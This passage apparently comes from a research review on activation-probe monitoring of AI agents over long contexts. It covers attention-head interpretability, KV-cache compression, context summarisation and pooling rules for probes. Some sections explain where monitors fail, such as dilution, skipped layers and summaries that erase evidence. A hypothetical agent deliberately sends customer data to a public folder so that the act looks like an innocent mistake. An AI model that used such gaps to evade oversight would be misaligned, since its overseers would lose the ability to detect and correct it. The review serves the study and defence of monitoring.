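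Later work makes such a watchlist look less useful. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that a test based on literal copying can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, so it selects heads by how much they attend from a question to the relevant passages. According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), the active retrieval heads also change as the model writes, and other heads can't replace those active at a given moment. A fixed list would therefore miss some retrievals.

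Retrieval heads seem to be limited more by the circuit that finds the right token than by the one that copies its content. Tokui and colleagues widened only one circuit at a time in models of 0.6 billion parameters. Models with queries and keys of 512 numbers and values of 128 averaged 37.8 out of 100 on long-context tests. Models with the sizes reversed averaged 31.3, the same as models with 128 for both. This evidence is tentative because scores varied by several points between training runs.

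### One head with several jobs, and one job across several heads

Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated things. It attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". A researcher who had studied only line breaks would have mislabelled the head.

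An attention head that does several jobs can use its OV circuit to write each result in a different direction, so later layers can tell the results apart. A single neuron can't do this because it writes in only one direction.

The opposite case, one operation spread over several heads, would be harder to detect. Researchers call it attention superposition, by analogy with the packing of many features into one vector. No single head's pattern would show the whole operation, and each pattern would also contain traces of other operations.

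There is indirect evidence that models spread some features over several attention heads. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports preliminary results from Anthropic on a trained replacement for an attention layer, in which each learned feature could use any mixture of heads. When each feature was restricted to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. A similar comparison suggested that some operations are also spread over several layers. But these results show only that descriptions with several heads are more compact, and the model may not be organised that way. Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, wrote in 2026 that they suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model.

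Heads can also stand in for each other. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that stopping Haiku 3.5 from repeating a name required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer starts. If so, finding one head inactive doesn't show that a fact failed to arrive.

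### Explaining a score by pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues' main contribution is a method for explaining why a head attends to a particular token. They use sparse autoencoders to write each activation as a sum of feature directions $u_a$ with strengths $f_a$. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one at each token:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; u_a W_Q W_K^{\top} u_b^{\top} \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

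The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to the link between features at two different tokens, so they can see what the attention was used for.

One of their examples resembles checking whether the folder in the command is the public one. They asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, in another version, whether it is red. They found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another that does so when they don't. Each group adds a different feature to the activation. When the researchers replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also helped the model check simple sums. If a model checked folders in this way, a linear probe could detect whether the two matched, even if it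 couldn't compute that from the separate facts.

The method explains individual attention scores, but a head's weight on the configuration line also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, which researchers still have to look through by hand. The autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained. In a multiple-choice example, the unexplained part hid how the model identified the correct answer.

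### Replacing heads with simpler ones

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) tries to undo attention superposition directly. It trains a substitute for each attention layer, called Lorsa, to produce the same output with many more heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 original ones in a layer. Each small head writes in only one direction, and only 128 are active at any token.

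This makes it much easier to see what a head copies. For the prompt "36+62=", three small heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. About 25% of the small heads did work that the original model spread over several heads. In an automated test on a smaller model, the small heads were about as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders.

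The QK circuits didn't simplify in the same way. Accuracy fell when the researchers gave them fewer dimensions than the original heads, so each group of 128 small heads in Llama shares one full-sized QK circuit. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble rebuilding attention patterns from pairs of single directions. So far, these methods are better at showing what a head copies than why it attends to particular tokens. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team has since combined interpretable attention with simplified feed-forward layers, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace Qwen3-1.7B in this way.

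### Training the model to use fewer links

Another approach changes the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, then trained the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. OLMo-7B kept only 0.44% of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In texts of 512 tokens, that leaves each head roughly one or two links per token.

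The remaining computation was much easier to follow. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and 9 heads were enough to explain 90% of its preference for the right letter in a copying task, compared with 61 in the original model. Across ten small examples, the researchers needed about one-sixteenth as many token pairs to explain how one feature influenced another.

A developer would have to deploy the retrained model to benefit, because the simpler circuits don't necessarily exist in the original. The results also come from short texts, with GPT-2 trained on sequences of only 64 tokens. Nobody knows whether a head could work with only one or two links per token when it has to search 140,000 tokens.

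### Half a trillion pairs

Each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, so a head has $n(n+1)/2$ attention weights for a text of *n* tokens, or about half a trillion for a million tokens. According to *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025), one head's weights for 100,000 tokens take up 20 GB when stored as a full square matrix. At that rate, the 272 heads of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, would need about 5.4 TB.

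An investigator who starts from one suspicious command doesn't need all of these weights, because the command itself has only 140,000 per head. Tracing the fact becomes difficult when it reaches the command indirectly. It could pass through any of about 80,000 tokens between the configuration line and the command, or through any of about 3.2 billion ordered pairs of those tokens if it passes through two. Each route can also use many combinations of heads.

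Rosser and colleagues' algorithm, Stream, avoids computing most of the attention weights. It divides the text into stretches, splits each stretch in half, keeps the halves with the highest scores, and repeats this until only small blocks remain. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The researchers then search for the fewest blocks the model needs to still write the same next two tokens.

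In a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links between tokens in texts of up to 10,000 tokens. In Gemma 3 1B, it removed 90% to 96% in texts of up to 20,000 tokens, and the link to a hidden sentence survived. In a text of 20,000 tokens, removing 96% still leaves about 8 million links per head. The researchers traced a complete route from the hidden sentence to the answer only in a text of 1,000 tokens. They make no causal claims, and their routes leave out the feed-forward layers.

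Stream could also discard the one line a monitor most needs if the lines around it are irrelevant, because in the early rounds it assesses a long stretch of text by one small block at the start. The two-token check detects this loss only if the model needs the line to write those tokens. For example, the check would miss the loss of the configuration line if the agent copied "south" from its own notes, because the command would stay the same.

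| Work | Largest models | Text length | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draye and colleagues | OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | links that a retrained model needs |
| Rosser and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | 1,000 tokens | a route from sentence to answer |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 tokens | what small substitute heads copy |
| Gema and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B | 5,000 tokens | heads that write the answer |
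| Rosser and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | 20,000 tokens | links that survive pruning |
| Wu and colleagues | Yi-34B, Mixtral 8×7B | 50,000 tokens | heads that copy a hidden sentence |

More detailed explanations tend to cover shorter texts. All of these lengths are well below the 126,000 tokens of earlier context at the median step in Claude Code. Luger and colleagues say that researchers have focused less on heads that often attend over long distances, and they call for work on long transcripts. For now, these tools are more useful for studying one flagged action in a shortened trace than for monitoring a whole session.

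### Does an agent's computation have a place to inspect?

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that longer-range tools wouldn't be enough. Most successful explanations of model internals concern a fixed prompt and one answer, where a few heads at a few tokens largely determine the result. An agent's decision can depend on many tokens and components and develop over many steps. A mistake may also happen long before its effects appear, so a researcher who examines the step that failed may miss it.

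The evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B acting as a web agent, choosing from a list of possible actions on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% referred to page elements that weren't on the list, often a search box that it seemed to expect. The researchers tried to correct this by strengthening some attention heads and weakening some feed-forward layers. The best combination fixed 8.9% of the invented actions but introduced errors in 2.4% of the valid ones. Across the whole dataset, that would be about 60 corrections and 34 new errors.

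This evidence is weaker than it seems, because strengthening a head strengthens everything it does, so the intervention could fail even if a few specific operations caused the error. A monitor also only has to detect a bad decision, which may be possible without knowing how to repair it. For example, Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, combine sparse autoencoders with linear probes to estimate, before each action, whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next tool call is. Gema and colleagues' results show that at least one part of an agent's work, retrieving a fact by its meaning, can depend on a few dozen heads. A more recent case study of the same web-agent failure, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), makes the more cautious claim that the computation "may be" spread over components, steps and positions.

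Running the model once over the full transcript also reproduces the activations from every step of a long session, apart from small rounding differences, because each activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. This works as long as the software hasn't replaced part of the history with a summary.

Tracing is harder when agents pass information to themselves in writing, as with the note "use south for exports". A trace from the command may stop at the note, and the researcher then has to start a new one from the activations that produced the note. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* automates this kind of repeated tracing for written reasoning. Its method, FlashTrace, finds the tokens that influenced an answer, then the tokens that influenced those, and runs more than 130 times faster than earlier methods. Adding a single repetition made its explanations substantially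 more accurate. The tests covered retrieval from long texts, mathematics and multi-step questions, but not agent sessions.

Some links don't pass through the model. Suppose the agent writes a script at token 30,000 that picks the public folder, and runs it at token 100,000. The script prints "south", and the agent copies the name into its command. The choice was computed outside the model, so no attention head carried it from the script to its output. A trace from the command would lead back to the printed word. The researcher would then have to know which script printed it and start again at the tokens where the agent wrote that script.

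## Do a model's design choices change what can be read from it?

Developers choose how many layers and heads a model has and, increasingly, how much of the context it stores. If those choices affect what a probe can read, a company could pick a model that is easier to monitor. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested for such an effect by training the same kind of linear probe on models of many shapes.

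### What a probe can predict beyond confidence

Carmichael's probes predict where a model makes mistakes. At each token, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a high loss means a bad prediction. A probe could predict much of this just by picking up how confident the model is, which anyone can see from the output. Carmichael therefore estimated the loss from two controls, the model's highest probability for any token and the length of the activation vector. The probe had to learn whether the real loss was above or below this estimate. Its score is

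$$\rho = \text{corr}\left(r_s - \hat r_s,\; r_\ell - \hat r_\ell\right)$$

where $r_s$ and $r_\ell$ are the ranks of the probe's outputs and of the losses among the test tokens, and $\hat r_s$ and $\hat r_\ell$ are the parts of those ranks that the controls explain. A score of 0 means that the probe adds nothing to the controls. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation was 0.514 without controls and 0.289 with them. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. Carmichael treats a score of 0.15 or less as no usable signal, because probes with random labels or too little training data also score near or below that level.

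The main experiment uses Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data at eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The 410-million-parameter model and two versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all with 24 layers and 16 heads, scored only 0.100 to 0.106. The six other models scored between 0.21 and 0.38. In the low-scoring models, no layer did much better, and small non-linear probes didn't reach the other models' range either.

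Narrow heads are an obvious suspect, since a head can copy information from only as many directions as its dimension. The low-scoring models have widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which 16 heads divide into head dimensions of 64 and 128. The same division for the other models gives this comparison:

| Head dimension | Low scores | Healthy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 410M (0.105) | 70M (0.301), 160M (0.382) |
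| 80 | none | 2.8B (0.208) |
| 128 | 1.4B (0.106 and 0.100) | 6.9B (0.240), 12B (0.238) |
| 256 | none | 1B (0.246) |

Head dimension alone therefore can't explain the low scores. The two best models have heads as narrow as any in the family.

The experiment doesn't identify another single cause. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effects of layer count and head count can't be separated, and models with more of both scored higher. The result could also be a coincidence. Two pairs among the eight model sizes share both their layer count and their head count, so the two lowest scores would fall on one of those pairs by chance one time in 14. The second 1.4B run, on a version of the data without duplicates, makes a fluke in one training run less likely.

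Carmichael also tested checkpoints that Pythia's developers had saved during training. After half a billion tokens, the 1B and 1.4B models both scored about 0.3. By 34 billion tokens, both had fallen below 0.15. The 1B model then recovered and finished at 0.246, while the 1.4B model finished at 0.106, even though it predicted text better than the 1B model did. A model with 24 layers and 16 heads can therefore contain the signal, and training removed it. The scores also fluctuate. The 1.4B model briefly returned to 0.214 at 134 billion tokens, and anyone who tested the two models at 34 billion tokens would have rejected both.

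A model's training method, as well as its shape, affects what can be read from it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, yet Mistral scored 0.313 and Llama 0.093. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

The practical difference between high and low scores was also small. Carmichael flagged the 10% of tokens with the highest probe outputs and, separately, the 10% with the lowest confidence. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has a high score of 0.255, the probe caught 9.8% of all errors that low confidence missed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 9.7%. A random ranking would catch about 8%, according to a calculation for GPT-2.

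These results are limited evidence about monitors for agents. Carmichael worked alone, tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and measured the scores on Wikipedia text rather than long agent traces. The scores also cover only what a model's activations reveal about its likely errors beyond what its confidence already shows. A model whose confidence reflected everything it had computed about those errors would score near zero, and that would not disadvantage a monitor. A probe for cyber-attacks looks for different information, which Llama 3.1 8B may represent well. Still, the results give developers a reason to retest their probes whenever they change or retrain a model, even if the new one has the same shape.

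### One short vector for all heads

Developers of newer models shrink the KV cache to save memory, which changes what later tokens can get from earlier ones.

In multi-head latent attention, each layer stores one short vector per token instead of separate keys and values for every head. In the notation used so far, the equations in *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) are

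$$c_j = x_j W_{\text{down}}, \qquad k_j^{\,h} = c_j W_{UK}^{\,h}, \qquad v_j^{\,h} = c_j W_{UV}^{\,h}$$

The layer stores a latent vector $c_j$ instead of separate keys and values for each head, and each head *h* derives its own key and value from it. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) reports that $c_j$ has 512 numbers and that the layer also stores a 64-number key, shared by all heads, that encodes position. The total is 576 numbers per token. Storing separate keys and values for 128 heads of dimension 128 would take 32,768 numbers per token, about 57 times as many.

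In ordinary attention, each head can copy from at most 128 directions of an activation, but different heads can use different directions and together cover the whole width. In latent attention, all the heads in a layer copy from the same 512 directions. In a model with a width of 7,168, information in the other 6,656 dimensions cannot pass directly to later tokens through that layer. It may still pass through another layer, because each layer has its own $W_{\text{down}}$.

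A monitor can still read the full activation. It can also read $c_j$, which contains nothing that the activation lacks but shows what later tokens can get from that layer. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) compared the two in a small model with a width of 512 and latent vectors of 128 numbers. In the middle of the model, linear probes identified the current token 96.5% of the time from the activation, but only 73.4% of the time from the latent vector. For part of speech, the figures were 97.5% and 89.1%. Probes on both vectors scored 95.5% on whether a token refers to a character, but this proves little, because most words in a story don't refer to one and a probe that always answered no would also score high.

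If large models behave similarly, a monitor reading the latent vector for the configuration line might detect that the line names a folder more reliably than it could identify which folder. The harm in the billing trace depends on the exact name. But this model has only 114 million parameters, and the researchers tested it on short, simple stories. The token's identity may also survive in a form that linear probes can't read.

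### Reading only selected tokens

Sparse attention saves computation by ignoring most of the context. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes a version of it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that *LiteTopK* (2026) calls the foundation of massively deployed models. In each layer, a small component called the indexer compares the current token *t* with every earlier token *s*:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\;\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

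The sum runs over the indexer's own small heads, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ depend on the current token. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and its attention heads attend only to those. The indexer still has to score the whole context at every layer, as *IndexCache* (2026) points out, but each comparison takes far less compute than it would in full attention.

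If the indexer selects the configuration line, the line shares a head's attention with far fewer tokens. With a score advantage of 10, it gets 91% of the head's weight among 2,048 tokens, compared with 14% among 140,000. If the indexer leaves the line out, the line contributes nothing, whereas in ordinary attention even a token with a small weight contributes something.

DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the main attention weights, added up over all heads. Suppose a layer has 128 heads and one of them puts all its weight on the configuration line. The line then has 1/128 of the total, and since at most 128 tokens can have a share that large, a perfect indexer would always select it. If dilution reduces that head's weight on the line to 2%, the line's share is only 1/6,400, and even a perfect indexer could leave it out. The facts most at risk are ones that a single head attends to, and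 only weakly. Such losses don't seem to hurt ordinary performance. On an independent long-document test, DeepSeek's first sparse model scored four points higher than its full-attention predecessor.

The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) accept a million tokens and merge neighbouring tokens before storing them. In V4-Pro, the larger model, some layers merge every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers and select the best entries to read. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries.

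| Model | Tokens per stored entry | Entries each token reads | Recent tokens it also reads unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 2,048 | none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 or 128, depending on the layer | 1,024 or all | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2 in the first half of the model, 1 in the second | 512 | 128 |

Each of the 512 numbers in a merged entry is a weighted average over the tokens, with its own set of weights. The model computes these weights before any later query exists, just as Alice has to write her message before she knows which folder Bob wants. An entry for 128 tokens holds only four numbers per token, so it can't describe them all precisely. At token 140,000, a precise copy of the configuration line would more likely come from a layer that merges four tokens at a time, which selects 1,024 of its 35,000 entries.

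V4-Pro also keeps four parallel residual streams for each token, or 28,672 numbers instead of the 7,168 for a single stream. Each layer reads one weighted mix of the four and adds its result back to them. A probe that reads only the mix can miss information that differs between the streams, so a monitor may have to read all four.

### Activations that the model never computes

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a design that poses a more basic problem for monitors. When the model processes a prompt or a tool result, every new token passes through the first 20 of its 40 layers, but only the last 128 tokens of the input pass through the other 20. For the rest, the later layers derive their keys and values from the output of layer 20. Tokens that the model generates pass through all 40 layers. This design nearly halves the computation needed to process input, which makes up most of an agent's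 context.

A probe at layer 25 would therefore have no activations to read for most of a long file or web page. If someone hid instructions for the agent in the middle of the page, the probe could detect them only through their effect on later tokens. A developer would have to put the probe at layer 20 or earlier, or use extra compute to run the skipped layers.

Replaying a session is also less exact than in an ordinary transformer. If part of the cache is missing, V4.1-Flash rebuilds it approximately from the last 128 cached tokens, so later activations depend slightly on where the software resumed. DeepSeek found that this barely affects answer quality, but a probe whose score is near its threshold could give a different result on replay.

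The cache uses 890 bytes per token, compared with 524,288 in Llama 2 7B at 16 bits per number. But 890 bytes is still about 400 times the 17 bits needed to specify a token, so the model has enough room to store the configuration line. It is less certain that later layers can find the line, because they share their selections. The 38 layers with sparse attention use only eight selections per token, three in the first half of the model and five in the second. In the second half, the first selection also picks up to 16,384 candidate positions, and the other four can choose only from those. If the line isn't among the candidates, 16 of the last 20 layers can't read it directly.

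These selections could also help an investigator rule out direct reads. The eight lists contain at most 4,096 entries and, apart from the last 128 tokens, cover everything that the command's tokens could read directly. If the configuration line is outside those 128 tokens and on none of a token's lists, that token didn't read it directly, which a low attention weight in an ordinary transformer can't prove. The fact could still have reached the token through another one.

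### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Recurrent layers don't keep earlier tokens at all. They update a memory of fixed size at every token. Linear attention is a common form, and its simplest version leaves out the softmax, so that the layer can add up the keys and values in advance:

$$\sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j \;=\; q_t \Big( \sum_{j \le t} k_j^{\top} v_j \Big) \;=\; q_t\, S_t$$

The matrix $S_t$ has $d_h \times d_h$ numbers. With 64 heads of dimension 128, a layer keeps about a million numbers, however long the context is. More elaborate versions of linear attention also let old content fade or overwrite it. Upstage's Solar Open 2 uses linear attention in three out of four layers. DeepSeek's engineers also treat V4's window of 128 recent tokens as a fixed-size memory. In V4-Pro, this window holds 65,536 numbers per layer.

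Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs a memory of at least on the order of *N* bits to average the data at arbitrary positions in a text of *N* tokens (the sparse averaging task). Like Alice, the network doesn't have the question while it reads the early tokens, so its memory must hold enough to answer any question that could follow. An attention head can instead look up the positions when the question arrives. In a preliminary experiment, attention also learned the task from far fewer examples than recurrent networks did.

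At current sizes, the theorem alone rules out little. One bit for each of 140,000 tokens takes 17.5 kilobytes, while a million 16-bit numbers hold about two megabytes. Interference is a tighter limit. If the keys point in random directions, looking up one key in $S_t$ returns its value plus a small part of every other value. With 128 dimensions and *n* stored tokens, this noise is about $\sqrt{n/128}$ times as large as the value. For 140,000 tokens, the factor is 33, so the configuration line would be lost. The layer therefore has to learn to store only some tokens, before anything shows which ones will matter. Hybrid models partly avoid this problem because their ordinary attention layers can still look up the exact line.

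One advantage of a fixed-size memory for monitoring is that a probe could read $S_t$ at any point without going back through the session, because $S_t$ contains everything a recurrent layer can pass from the past to later tokens. But the probe would need about a million inputs per layer, and a single fact might be only a weak signal among thousands of others. The theorem also applies to any monitor that reads a trace in order with a fixed-size memory, including the probe on Beam.

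### Agents that summarise their own history

Even a model that stores every token can lose its history when the context fills up and the agent's software replaces the old text with a summary. Developers have good reasons to shorten the context. When DeepSeek tested V3.2 as a search agent, more than 20% of cases exceeded the model's 128,000-token limit. Shortening the context raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 51.4 to 67.6. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes a milder form of forgetting, in which the software deletes the model's earlier written reasoning whenever the user sends a new message but keeps the tool calls and their results.

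Suppose the software replaces the first 100,000 tokens of the billing session with a 2,000-token summary. Later activations can then depend on the original tokens only through the summary or through files the agent reopens. If the summary includes "use south for exports" but omits that south is public, and the agent doesn't reopen a file that says so, the activations at the copy command can't contain that fact, even if the agent deliberately chose the public folder before the summary. The command would look like an innocent mistake, and the evidence of intent would be in activations from the deleted part of the session.

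When reasoning is deleted from an agent's context, a monitor that starts afresh with each new context loses the evidence in that reasoning, unless it keeps its earlier scores. Rerunning the model on the shortened history doesn't restore that evidence. Even the remaining tool calls get different activations from those they had when the agent wrote them, because the deleted reasoning no longer influences them. To keep the evidence, the monitor has to read the activations during the session, or the developer has to save the full transcript and rerun the model on it.

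The summary may be a good place for a probe, because the model has to condense the whole session into a few thousand tokens to write it. If the summary describes the three separate copies of customer data together, the activations there might contain the combination that was missing from the activations at each copy. But a summary meant to help finish the export may leave out copies that are already complete.

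## How does a monitor turn a million readings into one verdict?

Even if a probe reads every activation accurately, the monitor still needs a pooling rule to combine the scores for all the tokens into one verdict. That rule can make the monitor miss a harmful passage or raise a false alarm over one odd token, and both problems get worse as the text gets longer.

### The main pooling rules

Let $s_j = w \cdot x_j + b$ be a linear probe's raw score at token *j*. The simplest rule uses only the last token's score, $s_n$, because only the last activation can depend on the whole text. This rule relies on the model's attention heads to combine information from earlier tokens, but in long contexts their weights are spread over more tokens. Taking the mean of the scores instead gives every token's score the same weight.

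Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The probe has a second learned vector *q* and computes

$$\sum_{j} a_j s_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot x_i}}$$

It works like an attention head with one fixed query. Kramár and colleagues use ten such heads and first pass each activation through a small network. They also show that the probe doesn't have to start again at every new token. It only has to store its current average $A_n$ and the total weight so far, and then update the average:

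$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(s_{n+1} - A_n)$$

Here $\beta_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of the total weight. After 900,000 tokens of similar weight, that share is about one in 900,000.

The maximum rule takes the highest score in the text. Two other rules smooth the scores before taking the maximum. One uses a moving average, $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token's influence halves with each further token. The other averages the scores in every rolling window of *T* consecutive tokens.

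Suppose a text has a harmful passage of 200 tokens in the middle. Every token in the passage scores +5, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when its overall score is above 0. For attention pooling, suppose also that $q \cdot x_j$ is 5 higher in the passage than elsewhere.

| Pooling rule | Formula | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | −1 | −1 |
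| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | 0.2 | −0.9987 |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_j s_j$ | 4.84 | −0.81 |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | 5 | 5 |
| Moving average, then maximum | $\max_j m_j$ | 5 | 5 |
| Rolling windows, then maximum | $\max_t \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=t-T+1}^{t} s_j$ | 5 | 5 |

A harmless text has a mean score of −1, so in 900,000 tokens the passage raises the mean by only 0.0013. Lowering the threshold to −0.999 wouldn't help in practice, because the means of harmless texts differ by much more than 0.0013. With these scores, the mean stays above 0 only in texts shorter than 1,200 tokens.

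Attention pooling gives the passage 97% of the weight in the short text and 3% in the long one. To raise the pooled score above 0 in the long text, the passage would need an advantage of 6.8 instead of 5. In the short text it needs no advantage, since the plain mean is already above 0. Training a probe only on short texts therefore does little to make the advantage large enough for long ones.

### False alarms under the maximum rule

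The maximum isn't diluted, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a million tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm in a 1,000-token text is only 0.1%. Limiting false alarms to 1% of million-token texts requires lowering the chance per token to about one in 100 million. If the scores followed a normal distribution, this would only mean raising the threshold from 4.8 to 5.6 standard deviations above the average. But a developer can't assume that scores so far from the average follow that distribution, and measuring such a low false-alarm rate directly would take hundreds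 of millions of harmless tokens.

A monitor that can stop a model mid-answer in effect uses the maximum rule, because one high score is enough to stop the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's text classifiers against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), therefore used the highest score so far as the prediction during part of training. Only the highest-scoring token then affects each training update, which can make training unstable. The researchers blended this method with one that trains on every token's own score.

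Averaging scores over several tokens makes a monitor less likely to flag a whole exchange because of one odd token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with scores averaged over 16 tokens. If the noise were independent across tokens, this would reduce its standard deviation to a quarter. In use, they replaced the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

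Cunningham and colleagues also had to train the probe to score every token, using labels that apply only to whole exchanges. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless question, and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. They instead gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, so that it could learn to treat the opening as harmless. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of jailbreaks that got past the probe, and using both worked best. These tests used at most 20,000 tokens of context.

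A window that is too long can again hide a short passage. In the billing trace, suppose the twelve tokens of the copy command each score 10 and the tokens around them score 0. A rolling window of 10 tokens gives a score of 10, while a window of 40 gives 3. Ideally the window would be about as long as the harmful passage, but a developer doesn't know that length in advance.

### No rule is best on every task

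On short texts, the mean often works well. McKenzie and colleagues compared pooling rules on conversations of up to 4,000 tokens, using a probe that detects high-stakes situations. Attention pooling, the mean, and a softmax rule that weights each token by its own score did best. The last token consistently did badly, they argue, because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. But they found some dilution even at this length. Asking for a Barcelona itinerary before making a harmful request lowered the probe's score.

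Other tasks give different rankings. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested probes that detect made-up answers, and the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and question-answering dataset. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token was best for recognising environmental topics, and the maximum for social and governance topics. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, found that the mean beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another.

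*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains why combining positions can help. Each activation compresses and filters the text before it, so several positions together can contain a signal that no single position keeps. But these comparisons give little guidance on which pooling rule to use for a million tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses last-token, mean and attention pooling, all of which can lose a short passage in a very long text.

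### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published the most direct test of pooling at this length. They trained most of their cyber-attack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks that develop over several turns. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks, all under 10,000 tokens. The probes read activations from the model's middle layer.

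To make long test prompts, the researchers started with short requests and added related public code from GitHub until the prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, they put a request for a cyber-attack at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code. They removed long prompts whose harmful request also appeared in the training data.

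Each kind of probe was trained 100 times from different random starting points, and the version that did best on separate validation prompts was kept. The alarm threshold was set on those same prompts, which were all short, so each probe classified the long prompts using a threshold that had not been adjusted for them.

| Training | Pooling in the test | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
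|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, short prompts | mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Mean, short prompts | moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention, short prompts | attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, short prompts | maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention, short and long prompts | attention | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling windows, short prompts | rolling windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The last row is the probe that the researchers selected for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result:

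$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The probe divides weight among only the ten tokens in each window, so the other 900,000 can't dilute a harmful request. But they can still cause false alarms, because the probe takes the maximum over all windows.

An automated search found similar designs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best ones, started from attention pooling and tried about 2,500 probe designs. The researchers kept two, both of which use maxima. The better one missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of long harmless prompts. However, the search used some long prompts to score the designs, so it could favor those that handled length well.

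Small differences between the best probes mean little. The miss rates for probes trained on short prompts all match whole numbers of misses out of 231 prompts, so the selected probe's 3.03% would be seven misses and the moving average's 1.73% four. The difference between 99% and 3% is far too large to be chance.

### Did the pooling lose the signal?

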